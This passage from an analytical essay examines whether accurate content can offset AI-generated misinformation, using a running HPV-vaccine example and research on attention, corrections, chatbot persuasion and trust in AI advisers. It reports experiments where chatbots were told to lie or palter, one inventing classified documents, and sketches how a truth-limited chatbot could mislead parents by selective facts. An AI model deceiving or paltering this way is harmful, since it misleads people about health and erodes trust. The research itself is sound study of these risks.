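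How often people see a false post is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. *Believability and Harmfulness Shape the Virality of Misleading Social Media Posts* (2023) used ratings from Birdwatch, the early version of Community Notes, in which users of Twitter (now X) propose and rate notes on misleading posts. The misleading posts that spread most were those raters found easy to believe and not particularly harmful. The false share of what people see on a platform could therefore fall by half because harmless celebrity hoaxes became less popular, even if the infertility claim stayed as common as before.

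The data also have large gaps. Counts of links and website visits leave out memes, group chats and whatever people write themselves. Science Feedback's method picks up video but not private messages. The Facebook data it could download covered only pages with at least 15,000 followers or likes and verified profiles with at least 25,000 followers. Researchers have also done very little work on misinformation on television, where many people get most of their news. But incomplete data can exaggerate the problem too. Facebook once gave researchers a huge dataset that included only links with at least 100 public shares, which overstated the prevalence of misinformation by a factor of four.

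### When both sides publish more

People have limited time, so more content doesn't mean that they see more of it. Suppose a parent looks at 100 posts about the vaccine in a month, however many there are. Let *F* be the number of false posts in circulation and *T* the number of true ones, and suppose that each false post draws *w* times as much attention as a true one. The share of what she sees that is false is then

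*wF* / (*wF* + *T*).

With 1,000 false posts, 4,000 true ones and *w* = 1, 20 of the 100 posts she sees are false. If false posts draw twice as much attention (*w* = 2), 33 are false.

If AI doubles the output of both sides, the share becomes 2*wF* / (2*wF* + 2*T*), the twos cancel, and she sees as many false posts as before. The only difference is that each post, true or false, gets half as many views. This partly supports the offset argument, because AI has increased the supply of falsehoods without increasing her exposure to them. But the agency's extra work has only kept her information from getting worse.

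The two increases cancel only if both sides grow by the same proportion. If each side instead adds the same number of posts, say 5,000, there are 6,000 false posts and 9,000 true ones. Even with *w* = 1, the false share doubles from 20% to 40%. The accurate share falls because accurate posts started out more common. To hold the false share at 20%, the agency and its allies would have to add four true posts for every false one added.

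The number of accurate posts needed also depends on the target. For the parent to see as many true posts as false ones, the defender must produce *w* times as many posts as the attacker (*T* = *wF*). If *w* = 2, the defender needs twenty thousand accurate posts to match the ten thousand by invented mothers. To keep the false share down to *s*, the defender needs *T* = *wF*(1 − *s*)/*s*, which for 20% is 4*wF*, or eighty thousand posts. AI makes it feasible to produce that many, but it also lets the attacker double his output the next day.

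Total attention isn't completely fixed. A vaccine scare makes parents look for information they would otherwise ignore, so the agency may gain readers without taking any from its opponents. Both sides also compete for attention with other content, such as the Chinese government's distracting posts.

Treating *w* as a property of the post is a bigger simplification, because platforms decide what to show people and can change *w* overnight. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) followed more than 5 million posts from 40 news organisations and nearly 400,000 from 21 other pages. Between 2021 and 2024, reactions to the news posts fell by 78% while reactions to the other pages rose. The supply of news, interest in it and the number of Facebook users had not fallen. At the lower rate of reactions per post, the news organisations would have had to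 publish about four and a half times as much to get as many reactions as before.

The same changes especially hurt low-quality news sources. When Facebook relaxed its treatment of news in 2025, reactions to news rose again, especially for low-quality sources. So a policy that showed people more news also increased the relative reach of low-quality news. An agency can't match the effect of either change by writing more posts.

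### How much more attention false posts get

The best-known evidence that *w* is above 1 comes from *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018). The study tracked the spread on Twitter, from 2006 to 2017, of claims that six fact-checking organisations had investigated. The data covered about 3 million people and 126,000 cascades (unbroken chains of retweets that start from a single tweet). True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, whereas the top 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000.

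False claims were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones, even after allowing for differences between the accounts that spread them. People who spread false stories had fewer followers and tweeted less often. Automated accounts sped up true and false stories equally, so the researchers attributed the gap to human choices.

Vosoughi and colleagues suspected that novelty was part of the reason. For about 5,000 users who had shared the stories, they compared each story's topics with a sample of the tweets the user had been shown in the previous 60 days. False stories differed more than true ones from what users had already seen, and replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust. The researchers said this doesn't prove that novelty causes retweets. If it does, attackers have an advantage that AI can't easily give to defenders, because attackers can always invent new claims while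 the agency has to keep repeating that the vaccine doesn't cause infertility.

Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, reanalysed the Twitter data to test whether false news also spreads in a different way. When they matched true and false stories that had reached the same number of people, the patterns of spread looked the same, and false stories no longer travelled through longer chains or fanned out more widely. The remaining difference was infectiousness, or how likely each person was to pass a story on.

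In a simple model, a modest difference in infectiousness can produce a large difference in how many people share a post. Suppose each person who shares a post leads an average of *R* others to share it. As long as *R* is below 1, the expected number of sharers is 1/(1 − *R*). A true post with *R* = 0.5 averages 2 sharers. A false post that is 70% more infectious has *R* = 0.85 and averages 6.7, more than three times as many. Lowering *R* from 0.85 to 0.75 cuts that average from 6.7 to 4. In Stanford News' *The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread* (2021), Ugander recommends asking people to think about accuracy before they share, which had reduced sharing of false news but not of true news in experiments. He expects restrictions on accounts with large followings to slow true and false news equally.

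The main objection to the 2018 result is that its sample left out true stories that everybody accepts. Altay and colleagues point out that fact-checkers investigate claims people are arguing about, so they miss uncontested stories that spread enormously, such as a British royal wedding or Lionel Messi's move to Paris Saint-Germain. Vosoughi and colleagues tried to address this by having three students check a second sample of stories that fact-checkers hadn't covered, but they had used an algorithm for detecting rumours to find those stories. *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors* also found that false rumours on Twitter produced larger cascades that lasted longer, about 150 hours on average compared with 72 for true ones. Studies comparing types of news source have given mixed results, and one that covered several platforms found no difference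 between reliable and questionable sources.

For ordinary news links, the best recent estimate is much smaller than 70%. In *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025) analysed more than 10 million posts with links to news sites, shared on seven platforms in January 2024. They compared posts by the same person, which removes differences in followers and popularity. A user's links to the lowest-quality sites got about 7% more likes and reshares than that user's links to the highest-quality sites. The pattern held on all seven platforms, including Mastodon, which doesn't rank posts by engagement, so at least part of it comes from what people like rather than what an algorithm promotes.

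The study could measure views only on X, where their relationship with quality was a fifth as strong as that of likes and reshares. Since the formula is about what people see, this puts *w* for news links barely above 1. High-quality news also received far more engagement in total because people shared so much more of it. However, the study rates whole websites, so it provides little evidence about made-up stories that anonymous accounts post without a link.

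Science Feedback compared accounts and found a much larger gap. On X and YouTube, accounts that had repeatedly posted misinformation got about five times as many views per post, relative to their follower counts, as credible accounts, and on TikTok about twice as many. The gap in likes, comments and shares was even larger, around ten to one on X. Science Feedback calls this the "misinformation premium" and attributes it to the platforms' algorithms.

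But credible accounts have many more followers. On X they averaged about 1 million, against 115,000 for misinformers. Misinformers got five times the views per follower from about a ninth of the followers, which comes to roughly half as many views per post as credible accounts. By the same calculation, they got about a quarter as many views per post on TikTok and 1.4 times as many on YouTube. These figures are approximate, since large accounts tend to get less response per follower, but they suggest that an established agency can start from a *w* below 1 on some platforms. A new account set up for the occasion does not have this advantage.

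Falsehood may not be the main reason for the premium either. Science Feedback also tracked accounts that were neither credible news sources nor repeat misinformers, many of which mostly posted opinions. On X, Instagram and TikTok, these got even more interactions per follower than the misinformers. Credible accounts are mostly news organisations and scientific institutions, and people's tendency to respond more to a person with views than to an institution posting headlines probably explains part of the gap. The agency could use this by having doctors or parents present the same evidence under their own names.

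True content gives less reason for optimism when it is a correction. *Reconstruction of the socio-semantic dynamics of political activist Twitter networks* examined 60 million tweets around the 2017 French presidential election, using a database of false stories and debunks that the newspaper Le Monde compiled. People shared the average false story 27.3 times and the average debunk 7.12 times, a ratio of nearly four to one. The researchers may have missed debunks from other newspapers, and only about one in 12,000 tweets linked to a false story. Still, this is the relevant comparison for an agency replying to a rumour, and it gives a much higher *w* than news links do.

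The value of *w* depends on what is being compared. It is close to 1 when the same person links to good and bad news sites, may be below 1 when a well-known institution competes with a minor account, and is perhaps 4 when a rumour competes with its debunk. The agency does best by publishing ordinary, interesting material about the vaccine before a rumour starts, and debunking only when it has to.

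Platforms could also lower *w* by giving people more of what they say they want. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults said they preferred high-quality sources but did not favor them in the posts they engaged with. When they arranged a news feed themselves, it resembled a feed ranked for maximum engagement even less than a random selection of the same posts did. So a platform that ranks by clicks and likes shows these users something quite different from what they would choose on reflection.

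### Do corrections reach the people who saw the falsehood?

A correction can reach a large audience and still miss nearly everyone who saw the claim it corrects. The attention formula doesn't account for this because it weights all readers equally.

*Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (2024) looked for posts on X that linked to fact-checks of election rumours spreading there. Even when fact-checkers had covered a rumour, posts about the rumour vastly outnumbered posts linking to a fact-check. People who helped spread the rumours were also very unlikely to interact with posts containing fact-checks, which circulated mostly among other people.

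Web browsing shows a similar gap. In *Outlet- and Topic-Level Selective Avoidance Limit the Reach of Content*, Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues recorded the articles that roughly 1,600 Americans opened around the 2020 election and roughly 1,500 opened around the 2022 election. They used a language model to identify articles that challenged claims of widespread election fraud with facts and evidence. In the 2020 period, Biden supporters saw an average of 14.3 of these articles, while Trump supporters, who were much more likely to believe the claims, saw 3.5. Fewer than half of all participants came across any article about election fraud.

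The evidence doesn't support the explanation that Trump supporters reject corrections. In a separate experiment with 3,847 people, Lavigne and colleagues showed half of them a shortened Associated Press fact-check. It reduced belief in false claims about fraud by 0.20 points on a four-point scale and made people better at telling true claims from false ones, with no measurable difference in its effect between Trump's supporters and opponents. The correction did some good for people who read it, but most of the people who needed it never read it.

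Trump supporters read about as much news overall as Biden supporters, but less of it was about election fraud, and the outlets they used for that subject challenged the claims less often. They weren't surrounded by false articles, and they didn't seem to be picking the agreeable articles within each outlet. So publishing more corrections in the newspapers that already run them would do little for these readers. An outlet they already use would have to carry the correction, preferably in a story about something they already follow. The study didn't cover social media or television, where they may have met both the fraud claims and some corrections.

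Suppose a false post about the vaccine reaches 100,000 out of a million parents, and the agency's reply reaches 200,000. If the two audiences were independent, 20,000 of the parents who saw the false post would also see the reply. If parents who saw the post were only a quarter as likely as other parents to see the reply, roughly the ratio between Trump and Biden supporters' exposure, only about 5,400 would see both. Even if the reply reached every parent who had not seen the post, it would reach only a quarter of those who had.

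In principle, AI makes it easier to improve this overlap than to increase volume. The agency can cheaply rewrite one review of the fertility studies for a local radio station, a football forum or a newsletter in Polish, but someone at each of these places still has to publish it. A chatbot can answer any parent who asks, but it reaches only those who start a conversation, and many people are unwilling to discuss politics with an AI. A platform can do better by attaching the correction to the post itself, as X does with Community Notes. The correction then reaches the same people as the post, except those who saw the post before the note appeared.

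## Do true claims persuade better than false ones?

When a parent has read both the infertility claim and the agency's reply, the result depends on which moves her more. The premise on persuasive force is that accurate content persuades at least as well as false content. A truth advantage, meaning the extra persuasive effect, if any, that an equally skilled persuader has when arguing for a true claim, would help further. If each accurate post moved the parent twice as far as each false one, she could read two false posts for every accurate one and end up where she started. The agency could then offset the false posts even if its own got somewhat less attention.

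### Two predictions

Costello and colleagues give arguments for and against the idea that true claims persuade better, and these lead to different predictions. If it matters most that the true side has more good evidence, that side should persuade more, especially when a parent asks follow-up questions. But a liar can use every true statement that supports his conclusion and add false ones, so he should do at least as well if the freedom to invent evidence matters most.

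Both arguments can be right, because they apply under different rules. If both sides are free to invent evidence, the true side benefits less from having more real evidence, and the two should persuade about equally well unless listeners notice the inventions. If both sides have to tell the truth, the true side should persuade better. The agency faces a third case, in which it has to be honest and its opponents don't. It persuades better than they do only if its extra evidence helps it more than the freedom to lie helps them.

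### When both sides may invent evidence

Costello and colleagues ran four experiments on conspiracy theories with a total of 3,996 Americans. They included only people whose initial belief in their chosen theory was between 25 and 75 on a 0-to-100 scale, and randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued either for the theory or against it. Participants could send up to ten messages before rating their belief again. They knew they were talking to an AI, but those who heard the case for the theory learned only afterwards that it had misled them.

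In the first experiment, the chatbot ran on a version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, without its usual safeguards, and its instructions allowed it to lie. Arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. One participant initially gave a rating of 49 to the theory that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The rating rose to 99 after the chatbot described supposedly classified documents and laboratory findings of metals in the air.

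The 1.5-point gap between the two average effects is within the margin of error. With about 1,100 participants, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 point in favor of truth to about 4 points in favor of falsehood. Results varied by subject. On COVID-19 theories, the chatbot raised belief by 20.5 points when it argued for them and lowered it by 17.5 when it argued against them. On theories about manipulated US elections, it raised belief by 13.6 points but lowered it by only 5.6. Only 56 people discussed the election theories, however, and the fall could easily be chance.

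The second experiment used the ordinary version of GPT-4o and got almost the same result, a rise of 11.9 points and a fall of 12.9. OpenAI's safeguards made no measurable difference. Results varied much more in the fourth experiment, which compared four frontier models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly refused to mislead people, which protects those who talk to it, but a propagandist can use whichever model complies.

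Participants' opinions of the arguments were a poor guide to the truth. In the first experiment, they rated the strength of the arguments at 4.11 out of 5 when the chatbot supported the conspiracy theory and 3.84 when it opposed it. They also thought the supportive chatbot gave them more new information and was less adversarial, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it. (One sentence in the paper, which pools the experiments, reverses the ratings, but the separate averages are clear.) The researchers suggest that the supportive chatbot made a friendlier impression because people had chosen theories they found partly credible, so it agreed with their suspicions while the other chatbot challenged them.

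Debunking produced large changes more often than promotion did, moving 16% of participants by 40 points or more, compared with 7%. Promotion persuaded many people that a theory might be true, while debunking persuaded a smaller number to mostly abandon one. The scale may explain part of this difference. The debunking group started at 55 on average, and someone who starts at 65 can fall by 40 points but can't rise by 40.

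Debunking also had a much larger effect than promotion on what people said they would post. If the same is true of what they actually post, that helps the true side, because people who half believe a theory but never mention it don't spread it.

### When both sides must tell the truth

In the third experiment, the researchers instructed both chatbots to use only accurate arguments (a "truth constraint"). Debunking worked about as well as before, but promotion lost more than half its effect. To check whether the instruction had worked, the researchers had another AI model with web search rate the accuracy of every factual claim from 0 to 100. A typical conversation contained about 40 claims.

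| Chatbot | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against | Accuracy of claims for | Accuracy of claims against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 70 | 79 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 77 | 89 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o with truth constraint | 4.6 points | 11.0 points | 90 | 91 |

The smaller rise has two causes. First, in about 15% of conversations, the chatbot didn't argue for the conspiracy theory as instructed. Often it started out supporting the theory but argued against it as it brought in accurate information. These conversations lowered belief by about 14 points. Second, the other 85% of conversations raised belief by less than the 11.9 points that the same model achieved without the constraint. Their average rise must have been about 8 points for the overall average to be 4.6.

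Costello and colleagues then compared only theories for which the chatbot would argue either side. Debunking was still more persuasive, by 3.2 points, although the margin of error ran from 0.2 to 6.1. So roughly half of the 6.4-point gap in the table came from conversations in which the model did not keep arguing a misleading case, and the rest probably came from the weaker evidence for the theories.

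This fits the prediction that truth wins when both sides have to be honest. But the agency can't make its opponents follow the same instruction. Its situation is closest to debunking with the truth constraint, which lowered belief by 11.0 points, against promotion without it, which raised belief by 11.9 or 13.6 points. These figures come from different experiments, but comparing them is reasonable because debunking had a similar effect in all three. An honest agency and a lying opponent would be close to evenly matched, with perhaps a slight advantage for the liar. The agency also has little to gain from lying, since the debunking chatbot did about as well when it had to be accurate.

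### Misleading people with true statements

Even with the truth constraint, the chatbot that argued for conspiracy theories made people believe them more, and its claims were nearly as accurate as the debunking chatbot's. Costello and colleagues also looked at the quarter of promotional conversations with the most accurate claims in each of the first three experiments. These conversations still raised belief by 13.4, 9.7 and 8.2 points, respectively. The researchers describe this as paltering (misleading people with true statements), and note that an AI model can draw on a very large number of true facts that seem to support a false conclusion.

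In an invented example, 200,000 girls receive the HPV vaccine in a year, and 1% of girls their age stop having periods for several months in any given year, vaccinated or not. About 2,000 of the vaccinated girls will therefore stop having periods within a year of vaccination. A chatbot limited to true statements and told to argue that the vaccine causes infertility can tell a parent that 2,000 girls stopped having periods within a year of their vaccination, that most of them had been healthy before it, and that missing periods can be a sign of a fertility problem. If all of this is true, a fact-checker checking each claim separately will find nothing wrong.

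The parent starts out 20% sure that the vaccine harms fertility, which is odds of 1 to 4. She assumes that hardly any healthy girls stop having periods for no obvious reason, so the 2,000 cases seem to her, say, four times as likely if the vaccine is harmful as if it is harmless. That raises her odds to 1 to 1, or 50%. Nobody has told her that 2,000 out of any 200,000 unvaccinated girls would have stopped having periods too. If she knew this, she should stay at 20% or go a little lower, because a harmful vaccine would have produced more cases than usual.

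Requiring each statement to be true can't prevent this, because the chatbot misleads the parent through its choice of which true statements to make. A stricter instruction could require the model to include any fact that would clearly change the reader's conclusion. That is close to Tarsney's test for deception, but it is much harder to check than a list of claims. The agency has to supply the comparison the chatbot left out. It can't simply deny what the chatbot told the parent, because 2,000 vaccinated girls did stop having periods.

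Some of the 4.6-point rise may have been justified, though. Participants chose their own theories, and Costello and colleagues, who used conspiracy theories as a stand-in for claims with little evidence, acknowledge that some are true. Someone who learns a relevant fact about a theory with some merit should believe the theory a little more, so the average probably reflects some legitimate persuasion as well as paltering.

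### More facts, lower accuracy

If persuasion depends on evidence, it matters whether listeners respond to its quality or just its amount. The largest study of this is Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models that tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. The researchers compared their opinions afterwards with those of people who had no persuasive conversation, and checked the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims. Political positions aren't usually true or false, so the study can't compare true conclusions with false ones, but it does show which kinds of argument persuade people and how accurate those arguments are.

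Models that the researchers told simply to be as persuasive as they could moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points, while those told to focus on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Some techniques from the psychology of persuasion, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than half a point. Across the different instructions, each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the versions tested, and for 75% among models that AI companies had trained for general use.

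Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. But accuracy tended to fall when the researchers made the models more persuasive:

- **Asking for facts.** When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o had instructions to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.
- **Selecting replies.** The researchers trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of a dozen or more possible replies. This made open models 2.3 points more persuasive, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points.
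- **Newer training.** The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive options. The resulting AI would move opinion by 15.9 points and make 22.1 factual claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. The average conversation in the study had 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. The listener would therefore hear about 15 accurate claims instead of 5, and between 6 and 7 inaccurate ones instead of 1.

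The study found no evidence that conversations with more inaccurate claims were more persuasive than others with the same number of claims. Telling one model to use fabricated information didn't make it more persuasive either, but this was a weak test because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. The inaccuracies look more like a by-product than a source of persuasion. A model that has to produce many facts quickly probably runs out of ones that are both relevant and true.

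Persuasiveness and accuracy don't always conflict. Among models the researchers trained in the same way, larger ones were more persuasive and more accurate. Training models on conversations that had gone well raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points without measurably changing persuasion. Developers therefore have some room to build models that are both accurate and persuasive.

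The importance of quantity helps the agency in one way, because it probably has more relevant true facts available than its opponents do and can use twenty of them where a leaflet might use five. But someone has to check that all twenty are right. If each claim independently has a 99% chance of being accurate, a conversation with 22 claims has about an 80% chance of containing no errors. At 95% per claim, the chance falls to about 32%. The work of checking therefore limits how persuasive an honest chatbot can be, as well as how much the agency can publish.

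The agency would gain little by copying its opponents' rhetoric instead. In *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation*, Nohlen (2026) showed 5,121 people in five European countries true and false statements about climate change, with and without seven common techniques such as loaded language and name-calling. Overall, the techniques reduced agreement, mainly with the true statements. Appeals to authority and false either-or choices helped false statements relative to true ones. A health agency that starts calling its critics names will probably lose some parents who would otherwise have agreed with it.

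### Questions with a known answer

Conspiracy theories and political opinions leave some doubt about what is true. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used quiz questions, which avoid most of that doubt. In the main experiment, 888 quiz takers answered ten two-option questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted with either a human persuader, who was paid for succeeding, or Anthropic's AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. They warned the quiz takers that their partner might not be helpful.

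Quiz takers chose the right answer 88.6% of the time when Claude argued for it, and the wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude argued for that. Many would have answered correctly anyway, so the gap between these rates doesn't measure how much more persuasive truth is. If people working alone get 70% of the questions right, truthful persuasion raises accuracy by 18.6 points, to 88.6%, and deceptive persuasion lowers it by 15.7 points, to 54.3%. If they get 75% right alone, truth adds only 13.6 points and deception takes away 20.7. The two effects are equal when people working alone get about 71.5% right, so small differences in how much people already know determine which effect is larger.

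The comparison with human persuaders doesn't depend on this assumption. Claude outperformed them by 3.5 percentage points when arguing for right answers and by 10.3 when arguing for wrong ones. This doesn't prove that AI is especially good at deception, because humans already succeeded 85% of the time with right answers, which left less room for improvement. But Claude's advantage clearly didn't depend on arguing for the truth. Liu and colleagues suspect that Claude was more persuasive partly because it wrote with more conviction, and a model can write that way about any claim, true or false.

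Prior knowledge seems to protect people from false claims. Most quiz takers rejected the wrong answer even when a fluent AI argued for it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found a truth advantage only when participants were already very confident in their own answer. Costello and colleagues chose people who weren't confident, which may be one reason they found no advantage in their first two experiments.

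### When somebody answers back

Outside an experiment, people can often hear from the other side, and Costello and colleagues tested a version of this. After the chatbot had argued for a conspiracy theory, participants learned that it had misled them and talked to a second chatbot, which had the transcript and corrected the false claims. This more than offset the first chatbot's effect. In the first experiment, it lowered belief by about 18 points, leaving people about 6 points below where they had started. In the second, they ended up about 3 points below.

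The false conversation may still have had a lasting effect. In the first experiment, people who heard only the case against the theory ended up 12 points below their starting level, twice as far as people who heard the falsehood and then the correction. This comparison is rough because the two kinds of debunking conversation differed. The correction also had advantages that an agency rarely gets, since it came immediately, addressed the exact claims each person had heard, and followed the researchers' announcement that the first chatbot was misleading.

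In 2018, the AI safety researchers Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two equally capable systems argue for different answers, and a less capable judge chooses between them. They assumed that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If they are right, a debate can favour the truth even when a single persuader is equally convincing on either side.

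Experiments on questions with known answers have had mixed results, according to the review in Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. Early tests used short debates in which the judge couldn't see all the relevant information, and the results suggested that this format may not be enough to improve accuracy. Akbir Khan and colleagues later found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges reach more accurate answers, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further. The last finding is the opposite of the pattern in the levers study, perhaps because a persuasive debater can also expose an opponent's errors.

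Carro and colleagues tested whether a model argues better for a position it favours. They posed 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions to four models several times in different words, and treated a model's consistent answer as its belief. They discarded every question that any model answered inconsistently, which left 145. The models then debated each other in front of an AI judge. All four won more often when defending positions that matched their earlier answers. The pattern also held when one model argued without an opponent.

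However, when a different AI judge compared individual arguments without knowing which ones matched the model's beliefs, it rated the mismatched arguments as clearer and more relevant. The first judge may have favored sincere arguments because it shared the debaters' opinions. It chose the same side in 78% to 86% of repeated trials of a question, whichever models were arguing. Carro and colleagues read the debate results as support for the assumption that lying convincingly is hard, but an AI judge that agreed with the debaters would produce the same results. The questions also had no correct answers, so even if sincere arguments had an advantage, that wouldn't show that true ones do.

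In debates where the models took turns, the AI judge strongly favoured the model that spoke second in five of the six pairings. Replying last may help an agency that responds to rumours, but it would help an opponent who replies to the agency just as much. Human readers might not share the judge's preference.

### Equal force, unequal exposure

The experiments provide little evidence that true claims generally persuade better than false ones. This doesn't mean that people can't tell truth from falsehood, or that accurate information is weak. An honest chatbot can produce a drop of 11 or 12 points in one conversation, which is a large effect. The premise about persuasive force nearly holds, at least for people who are undecided and pay attention. But the agency has no persuasive advantage to make up for weaknesses elsewhere in the argument.

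A false claim and a correction that move undecided people equally may not be equally powerful for the many people who already lean strongly one way. A parent who is only 5% sure that the vaccine causes infertility can't move down by 12 points, but she has plenty of room to move up. The agency can do little for her except help her resist the false claim, perhaps by giving her good reasons for what she already believes. A parent who is 95% sure may have heard the agency's arguments many times.

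Participants also heard from one side at a time, in a conversation they had agreed to have. This matters for posts and leaflets because Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with AI were 41% to 52% more persuasive than 200-word AI-written messages. If a parent scrolls past ten false posts and has one conversation with the agency's chatbot, that conversation may influence her more than any one of the posts. If she instead talks to a chatbot run by the agency's opponents and gets a leaflet from the agency, the opponents may have the advantage.

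Most importantly, the researchers in these experiments assigned the messages people heard. When true and false messages are equally persuasive, beliefs depend on who hears which message. In the earlier example, the false post reached 100,000 parents, and only about 5,400 of them also saw the agency's reply. Suppose the post raises belief in its claim by 10 points and the reply lowers it by 10. Average belief among these parents would still rise by about 9.5 points. If the reply were twice as persuasive, the rise would be about 8.9 points. If the reply still lowered belief by only 10 points but all of these parents read it, average belief would not rise.

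## Do people trust the right sources?

A parent who reads both the false post and the agency's reply can't run a fertility study herself, so what she believes depends largely on whom she trusts. The premise about trust is that people rely on trustworthy sources.

### Discernment and scepticism

Trusting a source means accepting what it says without checking. Discernment measures how well people place their trust. It is the rate at which they accept true claims minus the rate at which they accept false ones. General scepticism lowers both rates, so it can leave discernment unchanged.

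Suppose a campaign warns people to be suspicious of everything they read online. Before the campaign, they accept 60% of true news and 30% of false news, the rates in Acerbi and colleagues' simulation. Afterwards, they accept 50% and 20%. Discernment, the gap between the two rates, is still 30 points. But if 5% of news is false, 1,000 items include 950 true ones and 50 false ones. A person who sees them all now accepts 475 true items instead of 570, and 10 false items instead of 15, so she loses 95 true beliefs to avoid 5 false ones.

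The share of her accepted items that are true has risen slightly, from 97.4% to 97.9%, so the campaign's organisers could still report a success, but she is worse informed because she knows less. If a quarter of the items were false, as in Science Feedback's TikTok sample, she would lose 75 true beliefs and avoid 25 false ones. Unless the false items do much more harm than the true ones do good, the campaign breaks even only when half of what she sees is false.

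### Following an adviser with a bad record

Noticing which sources turn out to be right could serve people better than distrusting them all. Jones and colleagues tested whether people do this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 tricky questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. They then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually an OpenAI model, and could change their answers. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. In the first four rounds, a "helpful" adviser always argued for the right answer and an "unhelpful" one never did. In the fifth round, the adviser always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often the participant gave in.

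In the first two experiments, the last question was one the participant felt unsure about, and the adviser was right about half the time. In the third, the last question was the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser was always wrong. "Feedback" in the table means participants saw the right answer after each conversation.

| Experiment | Feedback | Gave in to an adviser that had been helpful | Gave in to an adviser that had been unhelpful |
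|---|---|---|---|
| 1, unsure participants | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2, unsure participants | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3, confident participants | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3, confident participants | No | 38% | 48% |

People who got feedback learned to rely less on the bad adviser. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no measurable difference, since the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. In the third experiment, participants were on average 95% sure of their correct answer, but without feedback nearly half switched to the answer of an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row.

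Feedback also made participants easier to mislead once the adviser changed its behaviour. After seeing it proved right four times, two-thirds of the confident participants gave up a correct answer on its advice, compared with 38% of those who hadn't seen the answers. The first group had trusted a source with a perfect record, as the premise requires.

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers and gave everyone feedback. Across all rounds, participants ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the humans 65%. The AI had an advantage from the first round, before either adviser had a record. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in AI and lose it only when they see the system fail. A perfect record also increased the AI's influence much more than it increased a human adviser's. In the last round, 90% of participants gave in to an AI that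 had always been right, and 55% to one that had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%.

Participants had some ability to recognize false arguments. In the third experiment's early conversations without feedback, the AI adviser persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for a right answer and 48% when it argued for a wrong one. But its bad arguments didn't make them trust it less later. Perhaps they felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Even participants who had feedback couldn't tell whether a bad adviser was mistaken or had instructions to mislead them.

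The truth advantage among confident people is consistent with this. Pooling the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that arguing for the truth raised the AI's success rate by about 1 percentage point with people who were 50% sure of their answer and by about 17 points with people who were 90% sure. But confidence is an unreliable defence. About 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, partly because the researchers had chosen questions that people tend to get wrong.

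Most participants were psychology students at one American university, and nobody earned anything for a correct answer. A parent making a decision about her daughter's health would probably be more careful than a student working on a physics puzzle, but she would also get much less feedback.

### Why the right answer seldom arrives

Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly ask an AI about things they don't already know, so they have difficulty noticing its errors. The outcome that could reveal an error may come years later and have many possible causes, and some political and historical disputes never get a decisive answer.

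The HPV vaccine has nearly all of these problems. It prevents cancers that would otherwise appear decades later, so a parent sees nothing happen when it works. A girl who is vaccinated at 12 may not try to have a child until she is 30. Suppose one couple in ten has trouble conceiving, whether or not the woman was vaccinated. If the daughter has trouble, her parent will seem to have proof that the invented mothers were right, and if she doesn't, the parent will have learned very little. Only a comparison of thousands of vaccinated and unvaccinated women can settle the question, and the parent has to trust somebody to make it and report it honestly.

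Political claims are often harder to check. A voter who hears that a tax cut will raise wages may see wages rise, but she can't see how they would have changed without the cut.

The agency could provide some feedback itself by making predictions that parents can check. If it says that the girl's arm will probably be sore for a day or two, the parent will know within days whether that was right. In the experiments, trust earned on one question carried over to the next. But nobody has shown that trust earned by predicting a sore arm carries over to claims about fertility. The agency's opponents could also earn trust by making safe predictions before they say anything false.

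### The liar's dividend

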